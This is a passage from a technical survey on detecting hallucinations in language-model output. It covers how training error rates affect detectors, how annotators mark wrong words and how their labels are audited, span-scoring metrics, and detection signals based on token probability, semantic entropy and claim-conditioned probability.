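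Huang and Lane tested how this kind of imbalance affects detectors that read text rather than hidden states. They compared a detector trained on PsiloQA with one trained on RAGTruth, a set of answers and summaries in which people had found relatively few unsupported words. The table gives both detectors' F1 scores on four sets of human-labelled text. Mu-SHROOM contains answers to open questions, and Zhou contains summaries by older models.

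| Test set | Share of words that are wrong | Trained on PsiloQA | Trained on RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mu-SHROOM answers | 32.6% | 0.556 | 0.435 |
| Zhou summaries | 46.6% | 0.547 | 0.357 |
| RAGTruth answers | 4.1% | 0.072 | 0.865 |
| RAGTruth summaries | 3.0% | 0.053 | 0.835 |

The detector trained on PsiloQA flagged too much where errors were rare, and the one trained on RAGTruth flagged too little where they were common. The scores exaggerate the contrast somewhat. RAGTruth's detector was tested on familiar data in the last two rows, and the two detectors use different underlying models. Huang and Lane also average F1 over responses, apparently giving a correct response a score near zero if the detector flags anything in it. The amount of text flagged is better evidence. On every test set of summaries, the amount that RAGTruth's detector flagged stayed close to the amount of error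 in its training data.

The same thing can happen to a probe, because its probabilities reflect how common errors were in training. If only the share of errors changes, a simple correction is enough:

corrected odds = probe's odds × (odds of an error in use ÷ odds of an error in training)

Suppose 96% of the training items were wrong (odds of 24 to 1), but only 10% of items are wrong in use (odds of 1 to 9). If the probe gives an item a 90% chance of being wrong, its odds are 9 to 1. Correcting for the difference in error rates gives odds of 9 × (1/9) ÷ 24, or 1 to 24, which is a 4% chance of being wrong.

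The correction doesn't change the order of the scores, so the AUC stays the same, and the AUC can be good even when the probabilities are badly inflated. The correction also doesn't help if hard questions produce different kinds of errors from ordinary ones. Huang and Lane likewise warn that balancing right and wrong examples isn't enough. They recommend training data that includes rare types of error and reflects how often errors occur in use.

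### When errors become rare

Better models should make fewer errors, which would make errors harder to collect. The evidence that they do is mixed, partly because published error rates measure different things.

OpenAI published a chart comparing the hallucination rates of GPT-5 models and earlier ones such as GPT-4o in long-form writing, all without web access. On LongFact prompts, the seven models' average rates ranged from about 1% to nearly 10%. On FActScore, which asks for biographies and includes little-known people, they ranged from 3.7% to 37.7%. Someone collecting errors from one of the better models will therefore find few with LongFact prompts and more by asking about obscure people.

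Figures for newer models are harder to interpret. *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls* (Blake, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra reduced factual error rates on internal benchmarks from 53.6% to 16.7%. The lower figure means that about one response in six failed when the model used little reasoning. A long response has many chances to go wrong, so this doesn't make the model worse than those in OpenAI's chart. If each response made 40 independent claims, a 16.7% failure rate would mean that less than 0.5% of the claims were wrong.

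The testing conditions also matter. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI reported GPT-6 Astra's best scores across all levels of reasoning effort. Two Stanford researchers told the magazine that the model's system card (its technical report) doesn't always explain the evaluations properly.

Some kinds of error have become much rarer. A Russian news article, Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, describes a Stanford study in which the newest models almost never invented references. The citation prompts in LongFact++ would probably produce few invented references from such models. Invented software packages have been more persistent. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, the five newer models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned, and the best of them did about as well as the best model from 2024.

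In HELM, 55% of the sentences from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model contained an error, compared with 30% of those from GPT-J, a smaller and older model. The counts don't show why, but a model that puts more specific facts into each sentence has more chances to get one wrong.

Hallucination rates on direct factual questions are a poor guide to errors in free generation. *Bigger models are not the way*, a June 2026 blog post on arrowtsx.dev, quotes results from AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The "hallucination rate" was 28% for GLM-5.2, 48% for Claude Fable 5 and 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Of the questions a model didn't answer correctly, this is the share where it gave a wrong answer rather than admitting ignorance.

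A model can have a lower rate of wrong guesses among the questions it doesn't answer correctly and still make more errors. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 5 of the other 10. Its rate is 50%, and it makes 5 errors. Another model answers 40 correctly and guesses wrongly on 12 of the other 60, so its rate is 20%, but it makes 12 errors.

When errors are rare, collecting them takes more checking and the labels get less reliable. The next table shows how many details a researcher would have to check to come across 1,000 wrong ones. It also shows what share of the flagged details would be wrong if the labeller had the same recall (80.6%) and false positive rate (15.8%) as that of Obeso and colleagues.

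| Share of details that are wrong | Details to check | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | about 3,300 | 69% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 36% |
| 1% | 100,000 | 5% |

If a model's error rate were 1%, nineteen out of twenty statements labelled as errors in the training data would be correct. A labeller that works well enough on an error-prone model could be almost useless on a better one. Obscure facts add to the work, because the checker has to find a reliable source first and may not succeed.

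Researchers can find more errors per hour by choosing harder prompts or by checking only the answers that look suspicious, but the errors they collect are then no longer a representative sample. If they record how likely each answer was to be checked, they can at least estimate the overall error rate.

Suppose a rough detector flags 200 of 10,000 answers as suspicious. The researchers check all 200 and find 60 errors. They also check a random tenth of the other 9,800 answers and find 14. Each of those 14 represents 10 errors, so the estimated total is 60 + 140 = 200 errors, a rate of 2%. Dividing the 74 errors found by the 1,180 answers checked would wrongly give 6.3%.

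### What to store

Saving the hidden states during the original run, as Su and colleagues did, is the safest option. When that takes too much space, a collector can recompute them later, but only with a complete record of the run. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the software and hardware, so an exact match requires those details as well as the weights and tokens. The record should include:

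- The exact weights, identified by release and preferably by a checksum, along with any later modifications to them.
- Every input token by its number in the vocabulary, including hidden instructions, chat formatting, worked examples and any documents supplied to the model.
- Every output token by number, including any reasoning before the answer. Text alone isn't enough, because software may later split "1952" into different tokens from the ones that the model sampled.
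- The numerical precision, software versions, type of hardware and batch size (how many texts the model processed together).
- A few original hidden states, with their layers and token positions, to compare with the recomputed ones.
- The temperature, other sampling settings and random seed. Forced decoding doesn't need them, but they show what chance the model had of choosing each token.
- The number of refusals and other discarded answers, the reason for discarding each one, and the chance that each remaining answer had of entering the collection.

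## Marking the wrong words and checking the labels

After collecting a model's text, a researcher has to find the errors and mark the words responsible. Knowing that a sentence is false isn't always enough to identify those words. "Elsa Varga was born in Szeged in 1952" is false because Elsa was born in 1947. Correcting the year would make the sentence true, but if her sister Anna was born in Szeged in 1952, so would changing "Elsa" to "Anna". The year is the error only because the user asked about Elsa.

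### One error at four sizes

People who agree that the year is wrong can still mark different amounts of text. Suppose the model splits the sentence into ten tokens: "Elsa", "Varga", "was", "born", "in", "Szeged", "in", "19", "52" and the full stop. The table compares four units, including the atomic claim, which is a short statement of a single fact.

| Unit | Marked text | Tokens marked | Marked tokens that need no change |
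|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest edit | 52 | 1 | 0 |
| Entity | 1952 | 2 | 1 |
| Atomic claim | Elsa Varga was born … in 1952 | 7 | 6 |
| Sentence | the whole sentence | 10 | 9 |

Annotators for the Mu-SHROOM benchmark were told to mark the fewest characters that would have to be edited or deleted to correct the answer (*SemEval-2025 Task 3*, 2025). This avoids labeling correct tokens as wrong, but annotators have to know the correct answer to decide what to mark. If Varga had been born in 1847, "19" would need changing too. An invented book title may have no correct version to compare with, and the smallest edit is then to delete the whole title.

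An annotator who marks entities can label a year as wrong without knowing the correct one. Labeling whole sentences is even easier, but then most of the tokens used to train a probe as examples of errors are actually correct.

A detector's score also depends on whether it is graded by token or by sentence. A detector that flags the wrong word in the right sentence gets full credit at the sentence level. When Huang and Lane asked GPT-5-mini to find the errors in Mu-SHROOM's English answers, its F1 was 0.642 by token and 0.944 by sentence.

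### From words to claims and back

Fact-checkers often rewrite a text as a list of atomic claims so that each can be looked up on its own. But the rewritten claims may not match the tokens the model generated. Suppose the biography continues, "Five years later, her family moved to Pécs." A fact-checker might rewrite this as "Elsa Varga's family moved to Pécs in 1957." The model never wrote "1957", so it has no hidden state for that token.

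If the family moved in 1952, the claim is false. But the phrase "five years later" is correct when counted from Varga's real birth year. The mistake is in the previous sentence, and a labeller who sees only the list of claims can't tell that.

The way a checker divides the text also affects the error rate. Splitting Varga's first sentence into "She was born in Szeged" and "She was born in 1952" makes half the claims false. If the checker also counts "Elsa Varga was born" as a claim, only a third are false. Belikova and Rykov therefore treat the division into claims as part of the measurement.

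Researchers can map labelled claims back to the original words. *HalluEntity* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) starts from 157 ChatGPT biographies that earlier researchers had split into labelled claims. One sentence reads, "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia." The claim about the date is true but the claim about the place is false, so *HalluEntity* labels "March 9, 1941" as correct and "Ramos Mejia" as hallucinated. It also labels neutral words such as "he" and "on" as correct. GPT-4o matched the claims to the words, and the team checked and corrected the matches by hand.

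The result was 18,785 labelled units, which averaged 1.63 words, and 15% of them were hallucinated. Yeh and colleagues call these units entities, but they include ordinary phrases such as "strategic thinking". Ordinary nouns were wrong about as often as proper nouns (33.6% against 30.9%), and adjectives were wrong 28.9% of the time. Words outside named entities had a lower error rate (18.2%) but made up nearly three quarters of the text, so by these figures they accounted for more than half of the wrong words.

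A labeller who checks only names, places, dates and numbers can therefore miss a lot. Three kinds of error are especially easy to miss:

- **Wrong relations.** "Varga taught Pál Kende" contains two real people, but Kende taught Varga.
- **Faulty reasoning.** "All her specimens came from Hungary, so the plant grows nowhere else" draws a bad conclusion from a true fact.
- **Omissions.** A biography might mention a prize and leave out that the jury later withdrew it. The text contains no wrong token to mark.

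### Checking entities with web search

Obeso and colleagues chose entities anyway, because an entity has clear boundaries in the text and a detector can score it as soon as the model writes it. They argue that false claims usually contain an invented or misused entity. Their labelling process works as follows:

1. Claude Sonnet 4, with web search, receives the user's request and the model's full answer.
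2. It copies out each person, organisation, place, date, quantity and citation, using as few words as possible. The instructions give "Sarah Chen" as a good extract and "Dr. Sarah Chen from MIT" as a bad one.
3. It searches for evidence and labels each entity "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". An entity has to be right in its sentence as well as real, so Szeged would fail as the birthplace of someone born in Debrecen.
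4. Software looks for each extract in the original answer and discards any that it can't match.
5. Every token in a matched entity gets the entity's label. "Not Supported" and "Insufficient Information" both count as hallucinated.

Claude, the labeller, occasionally "corrected" statements that weren't in the answer, such as a claim about Accel Partners investing in Facebook. The matching step removes these, but it doesn't check whether the label is right on an extract that does appear in the answer.

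In Varga's sentence, Claude should extract "1952" and label it "Not Supported", which marks both tokens, "19" and "52", as wrong. To deal with the extra token, Obeso and colleagues reward the probe during training for giving a high score to at least one token in the entity.

The labels sometimes go beyond entities, so the boundary between entity labels and claim labels isn't strict in practice. For example, in an answer about the court case *Riley v. California*, Claude marked the phrase "at his residence in San Diego", an invented detail about where the police arrested Riley.

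### What the audit measured

To check the labels, a person searched the web for 50 randomly chosen entities without seeing Claude's verdicts, and agreed with Claude on 84% of them. Because the sample was small, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. The check covered only entities that Claude had extracted, so it couldn't reveal errors that Claude had failed to extract.

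The test with 904 planted errors, which gave the 80.6% recall and 15.8% false positive rate mentioned earlier, could find errors that Claude failed to extract. A language model rewrote Wikipedia passages as conversation, and then a model inserted subtle mistakes, such as wrong dates and misattributed quotations. Claude correctly labelled every planted error it extracted. It never extracted the other 175, so better searching alone wouldn't have caught them.

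At these rates, as the previous section's table showed, only 36% of flags are correct when 10% of details are wrong. For 1,000 entities, the counts would be:

| | Flagged as hallucinated | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 wrong entities | 81 | 19 |
| 900 right entities | 142 | 758 |

Claude wrongly labeled 142 entities "hallucinated" and correctly labeled 81. Yet if the 19 errors it missed have no label, about 85% of the labels it assigned are right, because most entities are correct and Claude didn't flag most of those. That is close to the 84% agreement with the human checker. Overall agreement can therefore be high even when most of the "hallucinated" labels are wrong.

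This is an illustration rather than an estimate for the real training data. The 10% is assumed, and the rates come from planted errors, which Obeso and colleagues expect to be easier to check than a model's own errors.

### What wrong labels do to a probe and its score

Random labelling mistakes damage training less than you might expect from the 36%. If Claude's mistakes depended only on whether an entity was right or wrong, a probe with unlimited training data would learn to give about 0.16 to an entity that was certainly right and 0.81 to one that was certainly wrong. Those probabilities are distorted, but they rank the entities correctly, and AUC depends only on the ranking. With limited data, the noise makes the ranking harder to learn.

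Missed errors enter the training data as correct text. Obeso and colleagues limit the harm by giving tokens outside the extracted entities a tenth of the weight of tokens inside them.

Systematic mistakes are worse, because more data doesn't remove them. If Claude often flags true facts that few websites mention, a probe can get a good score by learning to recognise obscure facts instead of false ones.

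Wrong labels also distort the test. If the labeller's mistakes are unrelated to the probe's scores, the measured AUC is:

measured AUC = 0.5 + (a − b) × (true AUC − 0.5)

Here a is the share of "hallucinated" labels on wrong entities, and b is the share of "supported" labels on wrong entities. In the example, a is 0.36, and b is about 0 because Claude never labelled an extracted error as supported in the audit. A perfect probe, with a true AUC of 1, would then have a measured AUC of only 0.68.

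But the linear probe's measured AUC for Llama-3.3-70B was 0.87, so at least one of these assumptions must be wrong for the real data. Errors may be much more common than 10%. At the audit's rates, more than a third of the entities would have to be wrong for even a perfect probe to reach 0.87. The labels may also be more accurate on real answers than on the planted test, although the researchers expected otherwise.

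Claude and the probe might also make some of the same mistakes. Claude might fail to find a source for an obscure but true date, and Llama might also have been unsure of it when writing. The probe then gives the date a high score, and the test counts this as a success. This could make the measured AUC higher than the true one.

Relabelling 224 of the test answers with Claude Opus 4, a stronger model, raised the AUC by about 0.01. For example, the AUC of the smaller Llama's probe rose from 0.910 to 0.923. This suggests that the choice between the two Claude models matters little, but both may well make the same labelling mistakes.

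A larger human check would help more, especially one that samples flagged and unflagged entities separately. At the rates in the example, a random sample of 50 labels would contain only about 11 flags, too few to estimate what fraction of flags are correct. Checking 200 flagged and 200 unflagged entities would give usable estimates of both a and b.

### Where people draw the line

Human labels have problems too, because annotators disagree about what counts as a hallucination. For *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024), a forerunner of Mu-SHROOM, five people judged whether a reference text supported each output. Their verdicts were split too often for hallucination to be an obvious property, even though they only had to judge whole outputs. CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators also agreed only moderately on whether a response contained an error.

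Marking exact words gives people more to disagree about. Mu-SHROOM's organisers measured agreement with intersection over union (IoU), the number of characters that both annotators marked divided by the number that either marked. If one person marks "52" and another marks "1952", the IoU is 2/4, or 0.5. The average IoU was 0.485 on the English test set and 0.873 on the Italian one.

In *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 40 people correct 150 of Mu-SHROOM's Chinese answers instead of highlighting the errors. Four people worked on each answer in a word processor that recorded every change, and any token that a person deleted counted as hallucinated. Average agreement per token was 0.756, compared with 0.462 for the original highlighting. An average of about 157 tokens were marked as hallucinated by every annotator, compared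 with 30 for highlighting.

The gap may be partly an artefact. Two people marking tokens at random at the same rate would agree on at least half of them, so 0.462 is suspiciously low. The editors also used Google or GPT-4o, while the original annotators used Wikipedia.

Repair can also mark too much text as wrong. One answer said that David Sandberg's first film as a director was *Sex, Lies, and Videotape*, then added that the film won the Palme d'Or. The editor changed the title to *Lights Out* and deleted the sentence about the prize. But *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* did win the Palme d'Or, so training a probe on these labels would use a correctly recalled fact as an example of an error.

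Huang and Lane found signs that people also mark text that isn't wrong. GPT-5-mini's predictions overlapped 74.9% of the 10,066 passages that people had marked in the study's nine test sets. GPT-5.4 then reviewed the other 2,524 and judged 64% of them to be labelling errors. That would be about 16% of all the marked passages, but no expert checked these judgments, and two OpenAI models may well agree with each other even when the annotators are right.

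### Scoring a marked passage

Researchers call a marked stretch of text a span. When a detector's span differs from the annotator's, the detector's score depends heavily on the metric. Suppose a detector flags "1952" in Varga's sentence. The table shows the detector's score against four reasonable annotations.

| Annotator's span | Exact match | Character F1 | IoU | Span Coverage F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
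| 52 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1952 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| in 1952 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 1 |
| born in Szeged in 1952 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 1 |

Belikova and Rykov proposed the metric in the last column. It gives full credit when the detector's span lies entirely inside the annotator's, and none when it extends outside, as in the first row. They reason that an annotator who marks a long phrase may only mean that the error is somewhere in it.

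To see how often this matters, they compared the individual annotations of 154 English examples from Mu-SHROOM. In 6,280 pairs of annotations, both people had marked something but not the same text. Of these pairs, 1,403 (22.3%) were nested, meaning that both people had marked the same number of spans and one person's spans lay inside the other's. The rest differed in other ways, such as overlapping only in part or not at all, so a metric that does not penalize narrower spans handles only a minority of the disagreements.

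They then treated one person's annotation as a detector's output and scored it against everything the other annotators had marked. On 376 nested cases, the average scores were 0.03 for exact match, 0.50 for IoU and 0.61 for character F1. Span Coverage F1 was 1.00 by definition.

Changing the annotation unit along with the metric has a similar effect. In an example by Belikova and Rykov, the same prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00 when they compare it with character, word, entity and sentence annotations, each with its own metric. This is a single example and not a typical spread, but it shows why a span score means little unless the reader knows the unit and the metric.

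Span Coverage F1 is also easy to exploit. A detector that flagged one character inside each marked span would get a perfect 1.00 while covering only 3.1% of the marked text, with an IoU of 0.03. Belikova and Rykov therefore recommend reporting the new metric alongside one that measures overlap.

Exact span boundaries matter more for research on hidden states than for a user who only wants a warning, because moving the start of a span by one token changes which hidden state a probe is trained on. Keeping every annotator's marks lets a researcher train on the share of people who marked each token, or repeat the analysis with narrower and wider spans. Mu-SHROOM provides both the shares and a majority verdict.

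### Unverifiable statements and facts that change

The available evidence doesn't always show clearly whether a statement is true or false. In the *Riley v. California* example, Llama wrote that the police seized a BlackBerry Curve 8330. The sources Claude found mention a phone but not which model it was, so they neither confirm nor contradict this detail. Llama probably made it up, since few people would have recorded it. Obeso and colleagues count it as hallucinated.

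That rule suits a tool that warns users about details they can't confirm. It is less suitable for studying how models produce falsehoods, because it gives the same label to statements the evidence contradicts, inventions nobody can check, and true facts the search missed. Missed facts are probably most common for obscure subjects, where a model's own knowledge is also weakest.

Other datasets label at least some of these separately. Belikova and Rykov describe ANAH, which has separate labels for contradicted statements, unverifiable statements, and sentences that contain no checkable fact. A researcher can then train a probe on contradicted statements alone and see how it scores the unverifiable ones. If both groups get similar scores, the probe may be responding to the model's uncertainty more than to falsehood.

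Facts can also change after a model is trained. Suppose a model trained on text up to 2024 writes that Pál Kende directs the botanical garden in Szeged. If Kende retired in 2025, a labeller who searches in 2026 will mark the statement as false. But the model has accurately repeated its training data, and its hidden states may look just like those behind a true statement. A probe that doesn't flag the sentence is then scored as wrong for missing an error that the training data could not have revealed.

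Belikova and Rykov write world knowledge as W_t, where t is time, so whether a statement is factual depends on the date of the evidence. The date seldom matters for birth years and court rulings, but it often does for job titles, records, prices and populations. A researcher can leave out statements about facts that change, or judge them by what was true at the end of the model's training. Someone testing a tool for users would instead judge them by what was true when the model answered. Saving the source, its date and the original three-way verdict with each label lets others apply a different rule later without repeating the search.

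## What token probabilities reveal about an erroneous span

Once annotators have marked the wrong words, the quickest signal to compare them with is the probability the model gave each token. The model computes these probabilities anyway, so using them takes almost no extra time. Su and colleagues measured under 0.01 seconds for a response that took 1.52 seconds to generate. Token probabilities would be enough to identify errors if errors always had low probabilities and true statements always had high ones.

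### Log-probability, perplexity and entropy

A token's log-probability is the natural logarithm of its probability:

log-probability = log p(token | text so far)

When the model wrote Elsa Varga's birth year in the earlier example, it assigned probabilities of 0.49 to "52", 0.40 to "47" and 0.11 to "49". The log-probability of "52" is −0.71. Researchers often flip the sign to get the surprisal, which here is 0.71. Surprisal is zero for a token with probability 1 and rises as the token gets less likely.

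Perplexity summarises a stretch of several tokens:

perplexity = e^(average surprisal)

A perplexity of 3 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among three equally likely options.

Entropy describes all the options at one position, including those the model didn't pick:

entropy = −Σ p(v) × log p(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. For Varga's birth year, the entropy is 0.96, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three options. If "52" had a probability of 0.98 and the other two had 0.01 each, the entropy would be 0.11.

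The entropy is 0.96 whether the model writes the right year or the wrong one, because it depends only on the probabilities before the draw. The surprisal does depend on the draw, but here it is lower for the false "52" (0.71) than for the true "47" (0.92), so a detector that flags improbable tokens would be more likely to flag the correct year.

### From token scores to a span score

Most names and dates have more than one token, so a detector needs a rule for combining their scores. Suppose the biography continues, "She studied under Pál Kende in Pécs until 1968," with these invented probabilities:

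| Span | Token probabilities | Surprisals | Mean | Highest | Lowest | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pál Kende | 0.15, 0.45 | 1.90, 0.80 | 1.35 | 1.90 | 0.80 | 2.70 |
| Pécs | 0.30 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 1968 | 0.99, 0.10 | 0.01, 2.30 | 1.16 | 2.30 | 0.01 | 2.31 |

The order of the three spans depends on the rule. Mean surprisal ranks the teacher's name as most suspicious and the year as least. Perplexity gives the same order, with 3.85 for the name, 3.33 for Pécs and 3.18 for the year. The highest surprisal in each span puts the year first, and the lowest puts Pécs first. The sum, which ranks spans by the probability of the whole phrase, puts the name first and Pécs last.

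If only the year is wrong, scoring a span by its highest token surprisal works best, because the nearly certain "19" lowers the year's mean surprisal. But under this rule, one unusual but correct token can give a long span a high score. Summing surprisal also tends to penalise long spans, since every extra token adds to the total.

The token with the highest surprisal has the lowest probability, so a rule called "maximum" in one paper may be the same as one called "minimum" in another.

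*Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii et al., 2024) compared ways of combining token entropies within a claim. In preliminary tests, the maximum did noticeably better than the average or the minimum. One possible reason is that the signal is often concentrated at the start of an error. In *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026), average entropy rose from 1.18 to 1.66 at the first token of a hallucinated span.

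*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) detects hallucinations using the distribution of token entropies across a response, including the extreme values, rather than a single summary number. On eight question-answering benchmarks, this method did about as well as methods that generate several responses, although it needs only one.

### Improbable truths and probable falsehoods

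A correct token can have a low probability because the model could have said something else that was equally true. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a biography of the actress Taral Hicks, which lists the films *A Bronx Tale*, *Just Cause* and *Belly* but could have listed them in any order. If each film were equally likely to come first, the first title would have a surprisal of 1.10, well above the 0.71 of Varga's wrong birth year.

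Differences in wording can also raise entropy. According to *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026), entropy can be high because the probability is spread over different answers, or over different forms of one answer, such as "St" and "Saint". These two cases can't be distinguished from the entropy value alone.

A false token can also have a high probability. If many of a model's training texts gave Varga's birth year as 1952, "52" might have a probability of 0.98. Its surprisal would be 0.02, and no rule for combining scores would make the year look suspicious.

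Researchers have developed two main ways to deal with improbable truths. Neither does much about probable falsehoods.

### Semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed measuring entropy over meanings instead of words. The method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. A smaller language model checks whether each of two answers implies the other, given the question. If both do, they go in the same group.
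3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and compute the entropy of the totals.

In their example, a model answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). The entropy is 0.94 if these count as three different answers. Grouping the first two gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33.

A simpler version counts answers instead of using their probabilities, so it also works with closed services that return only text. Suppose a model answers a question about Varga's birth year ten times, each time in different words. Six answers give 1952, three give 1947 and one gives 1949. Grouping the answers by year gives shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which lowers the entropy from 2.30 for ten separate sentences to 0.90.

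*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) tested the method with ten samples per question. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, the method's average AUC for detecting wrong answers was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping. The models were Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, all from 2023.

The grouping step can go wrong. When Llama 2 answered a question about the launch of BSkyB's digital service, some samples gave the year 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The method put them in separate groups and wrongly predicted an error. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 grouping decisions by hand and found that 92.7% were right on one question set and 95.5% on another.

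Semantic entropy also scores the question rather than a particular answer. In the Varga example, the answers 1947 and 1952 both get 0.90. The score can indicate that an error is likely, but not which token is wrong.

Long text is harder, because a model that rewrites the next sentence of a biography may describe the person's family one time and their career the next. Farquhar and colleagues split each biography into claims and had a language model write questions that each claim could answer. They had the original model, GPT-4, answer each question three more times, computed the entropy over the new answers and the original claim, and averaged it across the claim's questions.

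In a test on 150 claims about 21 people, the method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true. But it takes a lot of computation. With three questions per claim and three answers to each question, a biography containing 40 claims would require 360 extra answers. The new answers also come from different prompts, so their probabilities and hidden states aren't the ones that produced the original sentence.

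### Claim-conditioned probability

Fadeeva and colleagues designed claim-conditioned probability, a method for long text that needs less computation. They point out that a model's probabilities reflect three kinds of uncertainty: which claim to make next, how to word it, and what the fact is. Only uncertainty about the fact suggests an error, so the method tries to remove the other two.

Suppose the model writes "She married a doctor." The word "doctor" had a probability of 0.30, and these were the main alternatives:

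| Word | Probability | Compared with "She married a doctor" |
|---|---|---|
| doctor | 0.30 | same meaning |
| physician | 0.20 | same meaning |
| lawyer | 0.10 | contradicts it |
| Hungarian | 0.25 | a different kind of claim |
| fellow (as in "fellow botanist") | 0.15 | a different kind of claim |

The method works as follows:

1. Take the ten most probable words at that position.
2. Put each one into the sentence in place of the original word.
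3. Use a small language model to decide whether the new text implies the original, contradicts it or does neither.
4. Divide the probability of the words that keep the meaning by the probability of those that either keep it or contradict it.

For "doctor", this gives (0.30 + 0.20) ÷ (0.30 + 0.20 + 0.10), or 0.83. The calculation leaves out "Hungarian" and "fellow" because choosing either over "doctor" would only change the topic. Every alternative to Varga's birth year, "1952", contradicts it, so the result is still 0.49. The raw probabilities wrongly make "doctor" look more doubtful than "1952", and the correction reverses that order.

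Fadeeva and colleagues score a whole claim by multiplying the results for its words and subtracting the product from 1. Words like "the" and "in" count as 1, so they don't affect the score.

On English biographies by four models, claim-conditioned probability had an AUC of 0.58 to 0.71, compared with 0.54 to 0.64 for the probability of the whole claim. The labels came from FActScore, used here as an automatic fact-checker, which agreed with human labels only 77% of the time. On 100 claims that people checked, claim-conditioned probability had an AUC of 0.78 and the probability of the whole claim had 0.67. FActScore had 0.72 even though it had access to Wikipedia, but with only 100 claims, the 0.06 gap between it and claim-conditioned probability could easily be chance.

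The method added 3% to 8% to the time needed to write and score 100 biographies, depending on the size of the small model. That excludes the time spent splitting the text into claims, which Fadeeva and colleagues did with GPT-4. About 5% of the claims from one model couldn't be matched to its original words, so they had no score.

Correcting for wording doesn't help when the model is confidently wrong. If "52" had a probability of 0.98, its claim-conditioned probability would be 0.98 too.

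### False alarms in HalluEntity

Yeh and colleagues used the labelled words and phrases in HalluEntity to test whether such scores can locate errors. They ran the dataset's ChatGPT-generated biographies through 17 open models, from the 2.7-billion-parameter phi-2 to Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, and averaged the token scores within each labelled word or phrase.

The methods compared were surprisal, entropy, claim-conditioned probability, and two that use more of the context, SAR and Focus. SAR (Shifting Attention to Relevance) multiplies each token's surprisal by how much the sentence's meaning changes when that token is removed. Focus scores only keywords such as names, nouns and numbers. It adjusts the probabilities for how common each word is, and adds to each token's score part of the scores of earlier tokens that the model's attention links to it.

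The results for Llama 3 8B were typical. Precision, recall and F1 are calculated at the threshold that gave the best F1 on the same data, so they are somewhat optimistic.

| Method | AUC | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.28 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.57 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
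| Focus | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.48 |

Since 15% of the units are hallucinated, flagging every unit would give a precision of 0.15 and an F1 of 0.26. Surprisal barely improves on either score. Its precision and recall imply that it caught about 2,100 of the roughly 2,800 errors but also flagged about 9,500 correct units, or 60% of them. Focus flagged about 3,000 correct units.

Larger models didn't help much. Surprisal had an AUC of 0.568 with Llama 3 8B and 0.574 with Llama 3 70B. The highest AUC was 0.619, with phi-2. When fewer than 10% of a biography's units were wrong, all five methods had an F1 of only about 0.2.

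The models' surprisal also tended to be higher at the beginning of sentences than towards the end, although errors made up 9% of the first six words and 36% of the last six. A detector based on surprisal therefore raises more false alarms early in a sentence and misses more errors later.

Some of Focus's advantage may come from word type rather than the model's uncertainty. Nouns and numbers in these biographies are wrong about three times as often as prepositions, so a detector that ignores prepositions gains accuracy without using probabilities. Among named entities, Focus still produced many false alarms, including "American" and *A Bronx Tale* in the biography of Hicks.

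Claim-conditioned probability did worse here than in the tests by Fadeeva and colleagues. With 16 of the 17 models, its best F1 came from flagging everything. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Fadeeva and colleagues scored whole claims, while Yeh and colleagues scored short units, including words like "is".

The two teams also disagree about which model's probabilities to use. None of the 17 models wrote the biographies, and Fadeeva and colleagues argue that this biases the results. Yeh and colleagues reply that different models give similar scores to the same text, but they checked this on text written by open models, not by ChatGPT.

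### Confident errors

A model might be confidently wrong because it learned something false. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) looked for a stranger case, in which a model gives a wrong answer with high confidence even though it can answer the question correctly.

They began with trivia and search questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six, then asked the same questions after a short introduction. One introduction was from a child who wanted help with a school project. Another, which contained some spelling mistakes, described two students, Alice and Bob, taking a test that Bob only needed to pass. When the model gave a wrong answer, the team measured its confidence using the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy.

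The threshold for counting an answer as confident was the one that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as confident. The models were versions of Mistral, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 with 7 to 27 billion parameters.

Models trained to follow instructions seemed to assign even higher probabilities to their wrong answers. With the child's introduction, about 20% of the base Mistral model's wrong answers had a probability of at least 0.5, compared with at least 0.9 for about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's wrong answers.

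These errors often recurred on the same questions, so they don't look like random noise. For Llama on trivia questions, the sets of confident errors under the two introductions overlapped by 27%, compared with about 4% for same-sized random sets of errors.

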